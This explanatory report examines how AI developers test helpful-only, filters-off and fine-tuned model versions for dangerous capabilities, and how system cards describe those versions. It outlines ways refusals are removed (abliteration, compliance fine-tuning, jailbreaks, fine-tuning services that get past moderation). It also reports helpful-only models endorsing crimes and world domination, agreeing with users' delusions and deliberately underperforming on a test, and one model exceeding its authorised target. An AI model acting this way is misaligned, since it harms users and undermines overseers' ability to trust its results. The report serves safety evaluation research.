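# Claims that AI safety evaluations covered helpful-only and safeguard-removed models

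## Refusal training, safeguards and the versions of a model that can be tested

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its language model Claude Opus 4.6 lists the versions that the company tested for catastrophic risks. One entry is "Multiple 'helpful-only' snapshots", which Anthropic explains as "models where safeguards and other harmlessness training were removed". AI developers often make such statements. They test these versions to learn how much harm a model could help with if it had no safeguards or harmlessness training, because some users will try to get around them. The value of such a statement depends on how the developer built the model, where its refusals come from, and which of several possible versions the testers used.

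### How a model comes to refuse

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, describes model development in stages. The first major stage is pretraining, in which a developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts connect. The model learns much of what it knows about chemistry or computer security during this stage, unless the developer has filtered that material out of the data.

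Pretraining produces a base model with broad knowledge but no set way of responding to users. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train it further on chosen examples (fine-tuning) and use reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs they want and penalises the others. For Opus 4.6, the rewards came partly from human feedback and partly from the feedback of other AI systems.

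Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, define a refusal as a non-informative response to a user's query. They also cite research in which attackers restored a model's unsafe behaviour by fine-tuning it, which suggests that refusal training leaves much of the underlying knowledge in place and changes what the model does with it.

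A trained safeguard does not always produce an outright refusal. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a post of August 2025, gives the example of a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The user may be planning a holiday show or building explosives, and the question alone does not show which. OpenAI's newer training aims for the most helpful answer within safety limits, so the model may withhold part of an answer without refusing. The refusal boundary can also vary by user. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had trained the model to refuse requests on more dual-use topics when the company has flagged a user as potentially high risk.

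Developers put other safeguards around the model. The most important for this subject is the classifier, a separate model that screens requests or answers and can block them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces a policy from Magic, an AI company working on coding models, that distinguishes classifiers from refusal training. Under the policy, Magic will train "harm refusal" into its models and may add "output monitoring" through classifiers. What happens after a block varies. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when the classifiers on Claude Fable 5.2 block a cybersecurity request, Anthropic serves an answer from an older model, Opus 4.8. For biology the substitute is Opus 5.

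A model's refusals are stored in its weights, while classifiers run separately on the developer's servers. Someone who copies the weights therefore gets the refusals but not the classifiers. Bengio and colleagues similarly distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines models with an interface and other components.

### What the tests are for

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Developers compare the results with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which their own policies call for stronger safeguards. *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets it if it can find and build working exploits for previously unknown flaws, at every level of severity, in many well-defended critical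 systems with no human help. A model also meets it if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. A model crosses Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but warned that such conclusions were getting harder to reach with confidence.

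Developers publish the results in a system card, a report released with the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for instance, has sections on training data, the company's internal use of the models, capabilities in each risk category, and safeguards.

If a tester counts only correct answers, a model that refuses a question about pathogens gets the same score as one that doesn't know the answer. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that the guardrails on a commercial product can hide how capable the underlying model is. This is why testers are interested in versions without guardrails.

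Developers can test many versions of a model because they save snapshots, which are copies from various points in training. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested several snapshots that had gone through broad safety training, several helpful-only ones and the final release candidate. Some did better on weapons questions and others on cybersecurity or autonomous work, so Anthropic included every snapshot's scores in its assessment. Many of its dangerous capability results come from whichever snapshot scored highest. This approach is cautious, but it means that a figure in the system card may describe a model that no customer used.

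### Four versions, four attackers

For misuse, the safeguards a model version still has matter more than when the developer saved that snapshot. A developer can test four versions that differ in their safeguards.

| Version | Safeguards that remain | Whom it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Product as served | Classifiers and trained refusals | An ordinary user |
| Filters-off configuration | Trained refusals | Someone who defeats the classifiers |
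| Helpful-only model | None, or close to none | Someone who steals or downloads the weights and strips out the refusals |
| Elicitation-tuned model | None, or close to none; the model has had extra training in the risk domain | Someone who also trains the weights for the harmful task |

To illustrate the difference with a harmless example, suppose a developer considers sourdough dangerous, and a user asks for a recipe for sourdough that will rise properly at 3,000 metres.

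With the **product as served**, a classifier recognises the topic and blocks the request. The user sees a notice, or perhaps a vaguer recipe from an older model. If the classifier misses the request, the model itself can still refuse. Even this version varies depending on how people reach the model. In its July 2026 tests of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found that the safety instructions it adds on claude.ai, its consumer site, made the model handle harmful requests better than it did when developers reached it directly without them.

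In the **filters-off configuration**, the request reaches the model, and the model declines it. This configuration is also used outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers two products with the same weights. Fable 5 was released to the general public with extra classifiers for fields such as cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted. The model still refused some requests without those safeguards. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that the successor, Mythos 5.1, refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models, while still helping with legitimate security work. Like these partners, an attacker who gets past the classifiers still has to persuade the model to comply.

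The **helpful-only model** answers without refusing. It produces the best sourdough recipe it can, which may be a decent recipe with the wrong adjustment for altitude, since nobody has trained it to be good at baking. This version represents what an attacker could use after stealing the weights or downloading them from a developer who published them. A stolen copy of the released model would still refuse at first, but the refusals are unlikely to last. Bengio and colleagues note that safeguards are easier to remove from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and that a developer cannot recall such a model after release. Bowen and colleagues add a worse possibility, that someone who breaks in could get a non-refusing copy the company kept for research.

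Some attackers can partly bypass a model's safeguards without access to its weights. A jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model do what it was trained to refuse, can bypass both the classifiers and the refusals, though it may work for one question and fail for the next. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a closed model through an online service, and Bowen and colleagues cite several studies in which attackers got past the moderation on such services.

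For the **elicitation-tuned model**, the developer goes further and trains a version on baking, and may also give it tools and many attempts. This version gets the altitude adjustment right, and the loaf rises. Elicitation is the general name for work meant to get a model to show its full ability. OpenAI uses the term "malicious fine-tuning" for its own form of this training, which imitates what an attacker would do. Such an attacker needs data, skill and computing power as well as the weights, so there will be fewer of them, but they are the ones a developer has most reason to worry about.

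An outside tester may have access to only some of these versions. Charnock and colleagues classify querying a helpful-only model, or one with its classifiers disabled, as black-box access, in which the tester sends requests and reads the answers. They classify unrestricted fine-tuning as white-box access, the deepest category, which also includes viewing the model's internal workings.

### Testing before and after mitigation

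Bowen and colleagues sort the tests into two groups. Post-mitigation evaluations test the model with its safeguards in place to estimate what an attacker could get out of it as deployed. Pre-mitigation evaluations estimate what an attacker could do with unrestricted access by testing a model that refuses nothing. Testers can't try every jailbreak, so a post-mitigation result is a lower bound on the harm. A pre-mitigation result can also be too low if testers fail to bring out everything the model can do.

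There may be no copy of a model from before the safety work began, although the word "pre-mitigation" suggests one. Bowen and colleagues point out that a developer may train a model to be useful and to refuse in the same process, and must then build a helpful-only model specially for the test. Their definition of "pre-mitigation" also excludes the filters-off configuration, which still has its refusal training. Tests of that version belong with the post-mitigation results, however dangerous the model appears.

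They argue for reporting both kinds of test because each leaves a question open. A model that reliably refuses to help with a weapon may lack the ability to help, in which case even publishing its weights could be safe. It may instead be very dangerous without its refusals, in which case the developer can perhaps offer it through a monitored service but should not release the weights. The refusals look the same in both cases. Releasing a model that agrees to help but has no dangerous ability may do no damage, but its willingness shows that the developer's refusal training is weak, and the next model may be able to help. Only a model that is both capable and willing is clearly unfit for release as it stands, and both tests are needed to identify it.

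Anthropic tested both a helpful-only version and the fully trained version of Opus 5 on running influence campaigns. The helpful-only version fell well short of the ability needed to run an operation by itself, a result that applies to someone who has removed the model's refusals. For someone using the model as Anthropic trained it, the relevant result is that the fully trained version refused.

### What "without safeguards" can mean

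The label "without safeguards" could apply to any version except the product as served, and developers have not used it consistently. In the Opus 4.6 card, removing safeguards is part of what makes a model helpful-only. Four months later, in the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic described Mythos 5 as "without safeguards, reflecting the model's underlying capabilities", meaning the model without the extra classifiers. Anthropic reported separately on a helpful-only version in that card. A reader who applied the earlier meaning to the second card would mistake results from the model without those classifiers for helpful-only results.

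Other phrases do not make clear whether a model's trained refusals had been removed. Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.8 was somewhat more capable than its predecessor on most cyber tests "when operating without safeguards". OpenAI reported in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra that the older GPT-5.6 Sol "without production safeguards" went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases. The word "production" suggests that only the layers around the model were removed, but does not confirm it. Bowen and colleagues found the same ambiguity in earlier reports. Anthropic had tested a "low-refusal" model without saying how often it refused, and Meta had described cybersecurity tests "without guardrails" in which the models still refused.

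How much the ambiguity matters depends on the task. Help Net Security reports that Opus 5.5 "with safeguards disabled" rediscovered 81.3% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities. Finding bugs is ordinary defensive work, which a model may well do with its refusals intact, so a helpful-only version might score about the same. On openly malicious tasks, the two versions' scores can differ widely. If a model could complete 80 out of 100 attacks but declines 30 of those 80, a test with only the filters off gives it a score of 50. Anyone who reads that as the helpful-only score would underestimate what a thief could do with a stolen copy by 30 attacks.

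## How a version without refusals is made and how it can differ from the released model

A developer usually has to make a separate version of a model to test it without its refusals. The four main ways to do this each change a different part of the model or its training, which affects how well the new version represents the one that customers use.

### Four routes to a helpful-only model

A developer can return to a snapshot of the model from before refusal training and train it to follow instructions in the usual way, leaving out the examples and rewards that teach a model to decline. This branch shares its pretraining with the released model, but the two are trained separately after that. If the developer later trains the released model to use a new tool or write better code, it has to train the branch to do those things too.

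The other three routes start from a model that already refuses. One is further reinforcement learning. The model writes its own answers to harmful requests, and the developer rewards the ones that comply, which makes compliance more likely. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues took this route with OpenAI's gpt-oss in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) and reported refusal rates near 0% with no loss on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

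In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with compliant answers written by people or another model. This adjusts the model's weights so that it produces similar answers. The model can also pick up other features of those answers, such as their tone and mistakes.

The fourth route is to edit the model directly. A language model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers. Researchers have found a pattern in those numbers, called a direction, that is associated with refusing. They can alter the weights so that the model no longer produces this pattern, a technique they call abliteration. The edit is meant to affect only refusals, but it also affects anything else the model uses that direction for.

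Developers can combine these methods, and their reports rarely specify which they used. Two Anthropic system cards contain hints, but neither is conclusive. The September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists a helpful-only version among the "different versions of the model during training", which suggests that this version branched off during training. The Opus 4.6 card uses the phrase "were removed", which suggests that Anthropic undid the refusal training afterwards.

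### Why there may be no earlier version to test

Branching works best when refusal training is a separate stage near the end. Bowen and colleagues warn that when a developer trains usefulness and refusal together, there may be no earlier version to branch from.

Suppose one in ten of a developer's post-training examples teaches refusal and the rest teach coding, writing and conversation. Training on this mixture adjusts the same weights for all of these purposes, so a snapshot from halfway through is half-trained at both coding and refusing. The only snapshot with no refusal training is the base model, which is not yet an assistant. OpenAI's safe-completion training combines helpfulness and safety even within a single answer. To undo that, the developer would have to change how it scores answers as well as leaving out refusal examples.

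A developer can make a version without refusals by repeating post-training without the refusal part, which is expensive but should closely match the released model, or by training the refusals out of the finished model. Bowen and colleagues' standard is that the version without refusals should be at least as capable as the released model on uncontroversial subjects, where neither refuses.

Even a base model may already tend to refuse harmful requests. In an experiment from a 2026 study of helpful-only models, researchers in MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program trained open-source base models to follow instructions using only transcripts of harmless maths problems. The models learned to follow instructions on other subjects too, but some often refused harmful requests, which the transcripts had not taught them to do. The refusals probably came from pretraining, since internet text now includes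 many conversations in which AI assistants decline requests. A developer that branches early therefore still has to check whether the branch refuses.

### Refusals that remain

A helpful-only model that still refuses some requests will score below its ability. The study tested Anthropic's own helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 on StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful requests. The Sonnet 4.5 version often refused, and the Opus 4.5 version did so to a lesser extent.

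Meta's cybersecurity tests "without guardrails", which Bowen and colleagues criticised, are an older example of how a report's wording can hide refusals. For these tests, described in *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 3 405B, the largest model in the family, to misuse a tool for running code, for instance by breaking out of the isolated environment around it. The model complied 1% of the time. When they added Llama Guard 3, a classifier that Meta publishes, the rate fell to zero.

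The criticism is only partly fair. Wan and colleagues use "guardrails" for add-on filters such as Llama Guard 3, so "without guardrails" meant that the filters were off but the model's trained refusals were intact. They were measuring how often the model would agree to a malicious request, so its refusals were part of what they needed to measure. The 1% figure would mislead only a reader who took it as a measure of what Llama 3 could do with its refusals removed.

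Other parts of the same paper used different versions. To test whether Llama 3 could trick people into opening malicious files, Wan and colleagues used helpful-only models so that safety training would not obscure the models' ability. For two hacking studies they used an "unmoderated" Llama 3 405B, a term they do not define. In one, the model attacked a Windows server on its own, and all its attempts to run exploits failed. They attribute this to its inability to construct a correct command, which is plausible because it did carry out the earlier network scans. The heading above those results, "Assessed risk without guardrail mitigations", also appears above tests of models with their refusals intact, so a reader has to check each experiment to find out which version it used.

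Dropping the refused questions and scoring the rest corrects for leftover refusals only if the refusals are random, and they probably aren't. Wan and colleagues found that Llama 3 tended to refuse more severe requests, such as help gaining administrator rights on a machine, and complied more often with milder ones, such as scanning a network. If the leftover refusals follow the same pattern, dropping the refused questions removes the ones that matter most.

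Anthropic has checked its own dangerous capability evaluations for leftover refusals, according to a system card passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. It drew 1,000 evaluation transcripts at random from a helpful-only snapshot, two partly trained snapshots and the final model, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade each for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low helpfulness. This can catch vague or half-hearted answers that a count of refusals would miss. However, because the sample mixed these models, a single rate for all 1,000 transcripts would not show how often these signs appeared in the helpful-only snapshot's transcripts.

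### Damaged ability and older snapshots

Training away refusals on a narrow set of examples can also weaken unrelated skills that those examples don't exercise. The MATS and Anthropic researchers mixed maths problems into their training data to guard against this. Abliteration carries a similar risk. In a comment on the study, one reader reported that an abliterated model became more likely to repeat popular falsehoods, although a probe of its internal state indicated that it still represented the right answer. This is informal evidence from one experiment, but a tester could easily mistake such a fault for ignorance.

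A helpful-only version can also lack skills because the developer made it too early. Reinforcement learning late in post-training may add much of a model's ability to write code or carry out long tasks, and a version split off before then won't have those gains. Smaller gaps matter less, but Wallace and colleagues, who ran their evaluations on a near-final snapshot with similar abilities to the released model, still warn that their numbers are not exactly comparable with those in OpenAI's model card. Anthropic states that the results in its September 2026 card come from the final snapshots unless it specifies otherwise. Helpful-only results are among the exceptions, so readers also need to know when the developer split off that version and how much training it missed.

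Leftover refusals, damaged skills and missed training all tend to lower a helpful-only model's score on tests of dangerous abilities. A developer that finds such an ability despite these flaws can therefore usually trust the finding. A low score is weaker evidence that the ability is absent, because the flaws could have caused it.

### What else changes when a model learns to comply

Compliance training can change how a model behaves on subjects unrelated to the requests it was taught to answer. One form of this is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault makes a model behave badly across many subjects. OpenAI produced it by rewarding its reasoning model o3-mini for giving wrong information or insecure code, and saw the strongest effect in a helpful-only version. The MATS and Anthropic researchers asked whether helpful-only training could cause the same problem without rewards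 for wrong answers.

They first examined five existing models: the three helpful-only Claude models, an abliterated version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and Jinx, a helpful-only version of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Jinx behaved the worst. On eight open questions that earlier researchers had used to detect emergent misalignment, it suggested criminal acts, expressed a wish for world domination and sometimes cited invented instructions to ignore human laws. The helpful-only Sonnet 4 gave misaligned answers much less often, and these usually expressed a wish for fewer restrictions so that it could help users better. Jinx and the helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 often expressed regret when a user asked about a harmful answer they had just given. Most of the five also agreed with users who described delusions.

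Developers had not published how they made these models, so the researchers could not trace what caused the faults. They instead trained their own helpful-only versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models, using supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning on harmful requests. These versions showed many of the same faults. As a control, the researchers repeated the supervised fine-tuning with the same amount of harmless data in place of the compliant answers. The control models mostly kept refusing harmful requests and showed no egregious misalignment, which suggests that the cause was the compliant answers rather than fine-tuning itself. Compliant answers from some sources produced more misalignment than those from others.

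Counting refusals is not enough, as the researchers' figures on political censorship show. Alibaba trains Qwen models not to discuss subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. When the ordinary Qwen3.5 model reasoned before answering, it refused 21% of questions on those subjects and gave a pro-Party answer to another 72.5%. The abliterated version refused none, but gave a pro-Party answer to 96.5%. Someone who counted only refusals would conclude that abliteration had worked perfectly, although the model had become no more informative. Similarly, a model could stop refusing a question about a pathogen but give an evasive or false answer.

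How much these side effects matter depends on what is being tested. A tendency to talk about world domination may not affect a model's score on finding software flaws. Agreeing with users' mistakes is more likely to matter, for example in a trial where novices plan laboratory work with a model's help, because a version that endorses their errors will help them less than its knowledge would allow. When its instructions gave it a goal that a high score would obstruct, the helpful-only Opus 4.5 also deliberately underperformed on an arithmetic test more often than the ordinary version did.

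A helpful-only model may not show what the released model tends to do. If the helpful-only model attacks a computer outside its assigned target, the compliance training may be the cause, and the released model might never do it. The released model might also have harmful tendencies that the helpful-only model lacks. Developers should test for tendencies on the version they intend to release and use the helpful-only version to measure ability.

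Better training can reduce many of the side effects. The researchers wrote a "constitution" describing the character of a model that helps with everything but otherwise behaves well, and trained models on questions about it. They also trained some versions on synthetic documents based on it. The models still complied with harmful requests, but showed less misalignment and expressed less regret. They also still tended to agree with deluded users, and the versions trained on synthetic documents were more likely to underperform on purpose.

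A reader who commented on the study had spent a week independently comparing methods. They reported that abliteration left a model's other tendencies mostly intact but did not remove every refusal. They also found that full compliance usually took supervised fine-tuning, which caused some misalignment, and much more when the example answers were enthusiastic than when they were neutral. If these results hold up, a developer may not be able to get full compliance and also keep the model's other behaviour close to the original.

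### Two checks on a helpful-only model

A report on a helpful-only model should give the model's refusal rate on harmful requests and its scores on harmless benchmarks, both measured before and after the developer removed the refusals. The refusal rates indicate whether the removal worked, and the benchmark scores indicate whether it damaged the model's general ability.

Bowen and colleagues measured both refusals and ability when they fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 models to comply. They measured refusals with AdvBench, a general set of harmful requests, and 39 dangerous chemistry questions. They measured ability with HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, and multiple-choice chemistry questions that models almost never refuse, although the knowledge they test is relevant to weapons. The table shows each figure before and after fine-tuning for four of the five models.

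| Model | Refusals on AdvBench | Refusals on dangerous chemistry questions | HellaSwag score | Multiple-choice chemistry score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 98% → 1% | 74% → 8% | 60% → 58% | 22% → 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99% → 0% | 80% → 8% | 80% → 80% | 54% → 52% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85% → 6% | 46% → 8% | 86% → 86% | 64% → 64% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69% → 5% | 64% → 21% | 86% → 86% | 66% → 66% |

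Refusals fell sharply and the scores barely changed, so the fine-tuning mostly worked as Bowen and colleagues intended. But the Llama 3.3 model still refused 21% of the chemistry questions, compared with 5% of the general requests in AdvBench. A developer that reported only the AdvBench figure would make the model look almost fully compliant, and then underestimate its ability in chemistry. The refusal rate needs to be measured on questions in the same subject as the dangerous capability evaluation, and ideally on the evaluation itself.

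The benchmarks must also be able to detect damage. The smallest model's chemistry score was already close to chance, so damage could barely lower it. Multiple-choice questions may also miss damage to a model's ability to do longer work. When Bowen and colleagues had the models answer the 39 chemistry questions in their own words, Llama 3.2 3B refused far less after fine-tuning, but its accuracy fell from 18% to 8%. They put little weight on this result because their automatic grader was inconsistent and the difference amounts to about four questions. The result is still a reason to choose harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. For a model that will attempt long cyberattacks, ordinary programming projects would be a better check than a reasoning quiz.

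Neither measurement would detect every side effect, so someone also has to read a sample of the answers. The abliterated Qwen model, for example, would pass a refusal check even though its answers don't reflect its knowledge.

### The security cost of keeping such a model

Storing a helpful-only model is dangerous if the underlying model is highly capable. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that a company may increase its security risks by building one outside its usual training process just to report on it. The extra copy may end up on systems with weaker protection, and more employees may be able to use it. Bowen and colleagues argue that companies can manage the risk with good security and strict access limits.

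A helpful-only version probably adds only modestly to the danger of weight theft, because stealing it only saves a thief the work of removing the refusals, which Bowen and colleagues describe as minimal. It is more useful to a dishonest employee who can only send requests to the company's models. That employee would normally face refusals and perhaps classifiers, but could avoid them by querying the helpful-only version, without stealing anything. Limiting who can query the model and recording what they ask therefore matter as much as protecting the weights.

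Companies already restrict access to models with weaker safeguards, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5.1. That model keeps its trained refusals, so a helpful-only version needs tighter limits. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers models run only inside the company, lists controls against the theft of weights, and includes a separate alignment assessment of "Claude Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals". Outside testers can query the model through black-box access, without a copy of the weights.

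A company could also delete the helpful-only model after testing. That removes the risk of theft, but nobody could then repeat the tests on it when better methods appear. Companies may also want to keep it for other work. The MATS and Anthropic researchers suggest that helpful-only models could be useful for training new models with different values, a task that an ordinary model might resist. A company doing that work cannot rely on written instructions to make the model safe, because most of the existing helpful-only models in the study kept helping with harmful requests even when explicitly instructed to refuse.

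## What developers' reports say they tested

In early 2025, most large AI developers published no clear results for a version of their model that did not refuse. That March, Bowen and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI surveyed the safety reports of six companies. Only OpenAI had compared a model with and without its mitigations. It published both sets of scores for its reasoning model o1 on tasks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and described how it ran the tests.

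Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 for CBRN risks. It reported whether they crossed set performance levels but gave no results for the versions customers used, so readers could not tell how much the refusals reduced the risks. For Gemini 1.5, Google reported testing only the version with safeguards. It said that the model refused more often than its predecessors, but not how often. Yet Google's cloud service let customers fine-tune Gemini 1.5 on any data, which Bowen and colleagues considered a trivial way to remove the refusals. Customers could therefore make a version that Google had not reported testing.

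Meta publicly described its CBRN tests on Llama 3.1 in a single sentence, reporting that it had found no meaningful uplift for malicious actors. Meta did not say whether the tested model refused requests. DeepSeek's report on V3 contained no safety evaluation. Alibaba's report on Qwen-2 included only a brief check of how often the model complied with requests about crime, fraud, pornography and privacy.

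In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, compared how seven developers had tried to bring out their models' full abilities in dangerous capability evaluations. Anthropic had tested a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI had tested one of o3. Neither reported fine-tuning a model on a risk domain. The institute found no mention of either practice from Google DeepMind or Meta, and no tests at all from DeepSeek, xAI or Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). However, Meta had used helpful-only versions of Llama 3 a year earlier, in work by Wan and colleagues.

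The institute's comparison also shows why two companies' helpful-only scores may not be comparable. In capture-the-flag exercises, a model must break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic reported how often models succeeded within 30 attempts, and OpenAI within 12. A model with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt would solve a task 72% of the time with 12 attempts and 96% of the time with 30.

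### Anthropic

Anthropic has described its helpful-only testing in more detail since the Claude 3 reports, but it still rarely reports separate scores for helpful-only versions. For Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic tested helpful-only snapshots alongside others and often published only the best score. In tests where the model worked through a task with tools, Anthropic sampled repeatedly from every snapshot.

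The helpful-only snapshots probably mattered little to one of the card's main conclusions, which was about whether Opus 4.6 had reached Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold. Low enough scores would have easily ruled this out, but Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the cutoffs. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on its staff's impressions of the model and a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 thought Opus 4.6 could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher, though some thought it might with sufficiently powerful tools and software around it. A model's willingness to answer harmful questions has little bearing on that judgement.

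For Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic ran only automated tests for chemical and biological weapons. It left out expert red-teaming, in which specialists probe a model by hand, and trials that measure how much a model helps people with a task. Its reason was that Opus 5 did not advance beyond Mythos 5. It ran the automated tests on several snapshots and a helpful-only version, and published the highest score across the snapshots for each test.

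This approach matters when a result is close to a threshold. Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable on its two long virology tasks, and Opus 5 scored 0.802 and 0.872. If another snapshot produced the 0.802, the released model may have scored below 0.80 on the first task. Erring towards the higher figure makes sense for a safety test, but readers cannot tell from that figure what either the released model or the helpful-only version scored.

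Which version of a model produced a score matters more for some tests than for others. In one test, the model receives RNA sequences with numerical scores, but no explanation of what the scores measure, and has to design better sequences. Little in this task would prompt a refusal, so a helpful-only version should have no special advantage. In another, the model has to design DNA that would get past the screening that gene-synthesis companies use to catch dangerous orders. A model with its refusals intact might well decline. Anthropic reports viable designs for 7 of 10 target pathogens, but doesn't say which version produced them.

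Some of the evidence on biology came from yet another version of Opus 5, which Anthropic called "an early snapshot." Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 did not cross the company's higher threshold, which concerns help with developing new chemical or biological weapons. It based this partly on a test in which a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan a harmless protein-design project. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. The Opus 5 snapshot delivered 17 unranked designs in one run and none in the other. Refusals are unlikely to explain the difference, but the snapshot may have lacked skills that Opus 5 gained later in training.

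### The influence-campaign test

The Opus 5 card gives the most detail about the two versions in its test of influence campaigns. Anthropic told each model to run a campaign lasting several weeks on several simulated social media platforms. The model had to discourage people from voting for a candidate in one scenario and inflame divisions between groups within a country in the other. It could create accounts, publish posts and track their performance, while the platforms banned accounts and limited its activity.

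Anthropic ran each scenario eight times at each of three difficulty levels and reported the median score, out of 32, at the hardest level. The helpful-only version of Opus 5 scored 23.5 on voter suppression and 26.0 on inflaming divisions. The helpful-only versions of Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 scored between 18.5 and 24. The fully trained versions of all these models refused to take part.

These results separate ability from willingness, as Bowen and colleagues recommend. Testing only the fully trained models would have been misleading, because all four would have appeared equally harmless. The results are incomplete because Anthropic does not report the refusal rate for the helpful-only versions or the number of attempts for the fully trained ones.

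It is also unclear how Anthropic got from the scores to its conclusion. It judged that Opus 5 was well below the ability needed to run such an operation alone and would need substantial human direction, although 26 out of 32 is 81% of the available points. Anthropic gave the scores without saying what score would count as dangerous. Less than six weeks later, it reported that the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 had scored within the range associated with the second tier of its harmful manipulation threshold. It called this result inconclusive because the test seemed to have become too easy and used simulated people as targets. Both concerns are reasonable, but the use of simulated targets is an equally good reason to doubt the reassuring result in July.

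### One label, several descriptions

In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic first writes that the helpful-only version "does not include any safeguards", then that its harmlessness safeguards were "removed", and later that it had "reduced harmlessness training". A model that fits the last description could still refuse some requests. This is plausible, since the MATS and Anthropic researchers found refusals in the company's helpful-only versions of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

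In the same card, "without mitigations" describes a test in which Opus 5 refused 93.75% of 112 harmful computer-use tasks. In a similar test with Anthropic's coding tool, the model ran without the extra safeguards the product might have and refused 89% of malicious requests. Both tests ran with filters off and measured how often the model's own training led it to refuse, so they could not have used a helpful-only version.

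In the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic writes that the helpful-only version "does not include any safeguards" and, in the next paragraph, that Mythos 5.1 "has no safeguards", which makes the two easy to confuse. Yet the start of the card describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards" in certain fields. Anthropic promises to state whether each section evaluated Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1. That helps readers tell the two products apart, but they still have to look for the words "helpful-only" to know whether the refusals were gone.

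### OpenAI

OpenAI reported paired results for o1 and later tested a helpful-only version of o3. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) records "reduced-refusal" snapshots for GPT-5.5, a 2026 model. The index grades nine companies on safety, using evidence up to June 3, 2026.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI used a snapshot representative of the launch model and another with reduced refusals. In biology and chemistry, it gave outside researchers snapshots with reduced refusals and turned off the content filters. For OpenAI's own biological tests, the institute lists only "multiple pre-release checkpoints," without saying whether any had reduced refusals.

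The term "reduced" is more compatible than "helpful-only" with a model that still refuses the worst requests. The difference could affect OpenAI's conclusion that GPT-5.5 was below its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which it based on the model's failure to produce complete working attacks on well-defended real systems without help. That failure is evidence of limited ability if the reduced-refusal snapshot tried and failed, but weaker evidence if it sometimes declined to try or if only the launch snapshot was tested.

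For AI research, the institute records no reduced-refusal version of GPT-5.5. This gap matters less because OpenAI's tests consisted of tasks that a model is unlikely to refuse, such as fixing bugs in research code and entering machine-learning competitions.

The index does not cover GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released three months after the cut-off. The phrase "without production safeguards" in Astra's launch post refers to the older GPT-5.6 Sol. It is too ambiguous to count as a claim that OpenAI removed that model's refusals.

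### Google DeepMind

The Future of Life Institute records no helpful-only or reduced-refusal version for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its entry lists other ways Google tried to bring out the model's abilities, including software tools, conversations with several rounds of questions, and Deep Think, a mode that gives the model more time to reason. Some of these details come from Google's earlier report on Gemini 3 Pro, to which the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card refers readers.

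This absence makes Google's biological results harder to interpret. Google concluded that Gemini 3.1 Pro could give accurate and usable information, but not instructions that were new, complete or detailed enough at critical stages to help an attacker significantly. The model may not know more than that, or it may have been trained to leave out the most dangerous details. Only testing a version without such training could show which explanation is right.

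Google tested the model's cybersecurity skills with and without Deep Think, and the model did significantly worse with it. The model reached Google's alert threshold but not the capability threshold above it. For the other risks, the institute lists only Deep Think as the version tested. If extra reasoning lowered the cybersecurity score, Google needs to explain why it relied on that mode for the other risks. Google also changed the model after the final round of safety tests, though it disclosed and described the changes.

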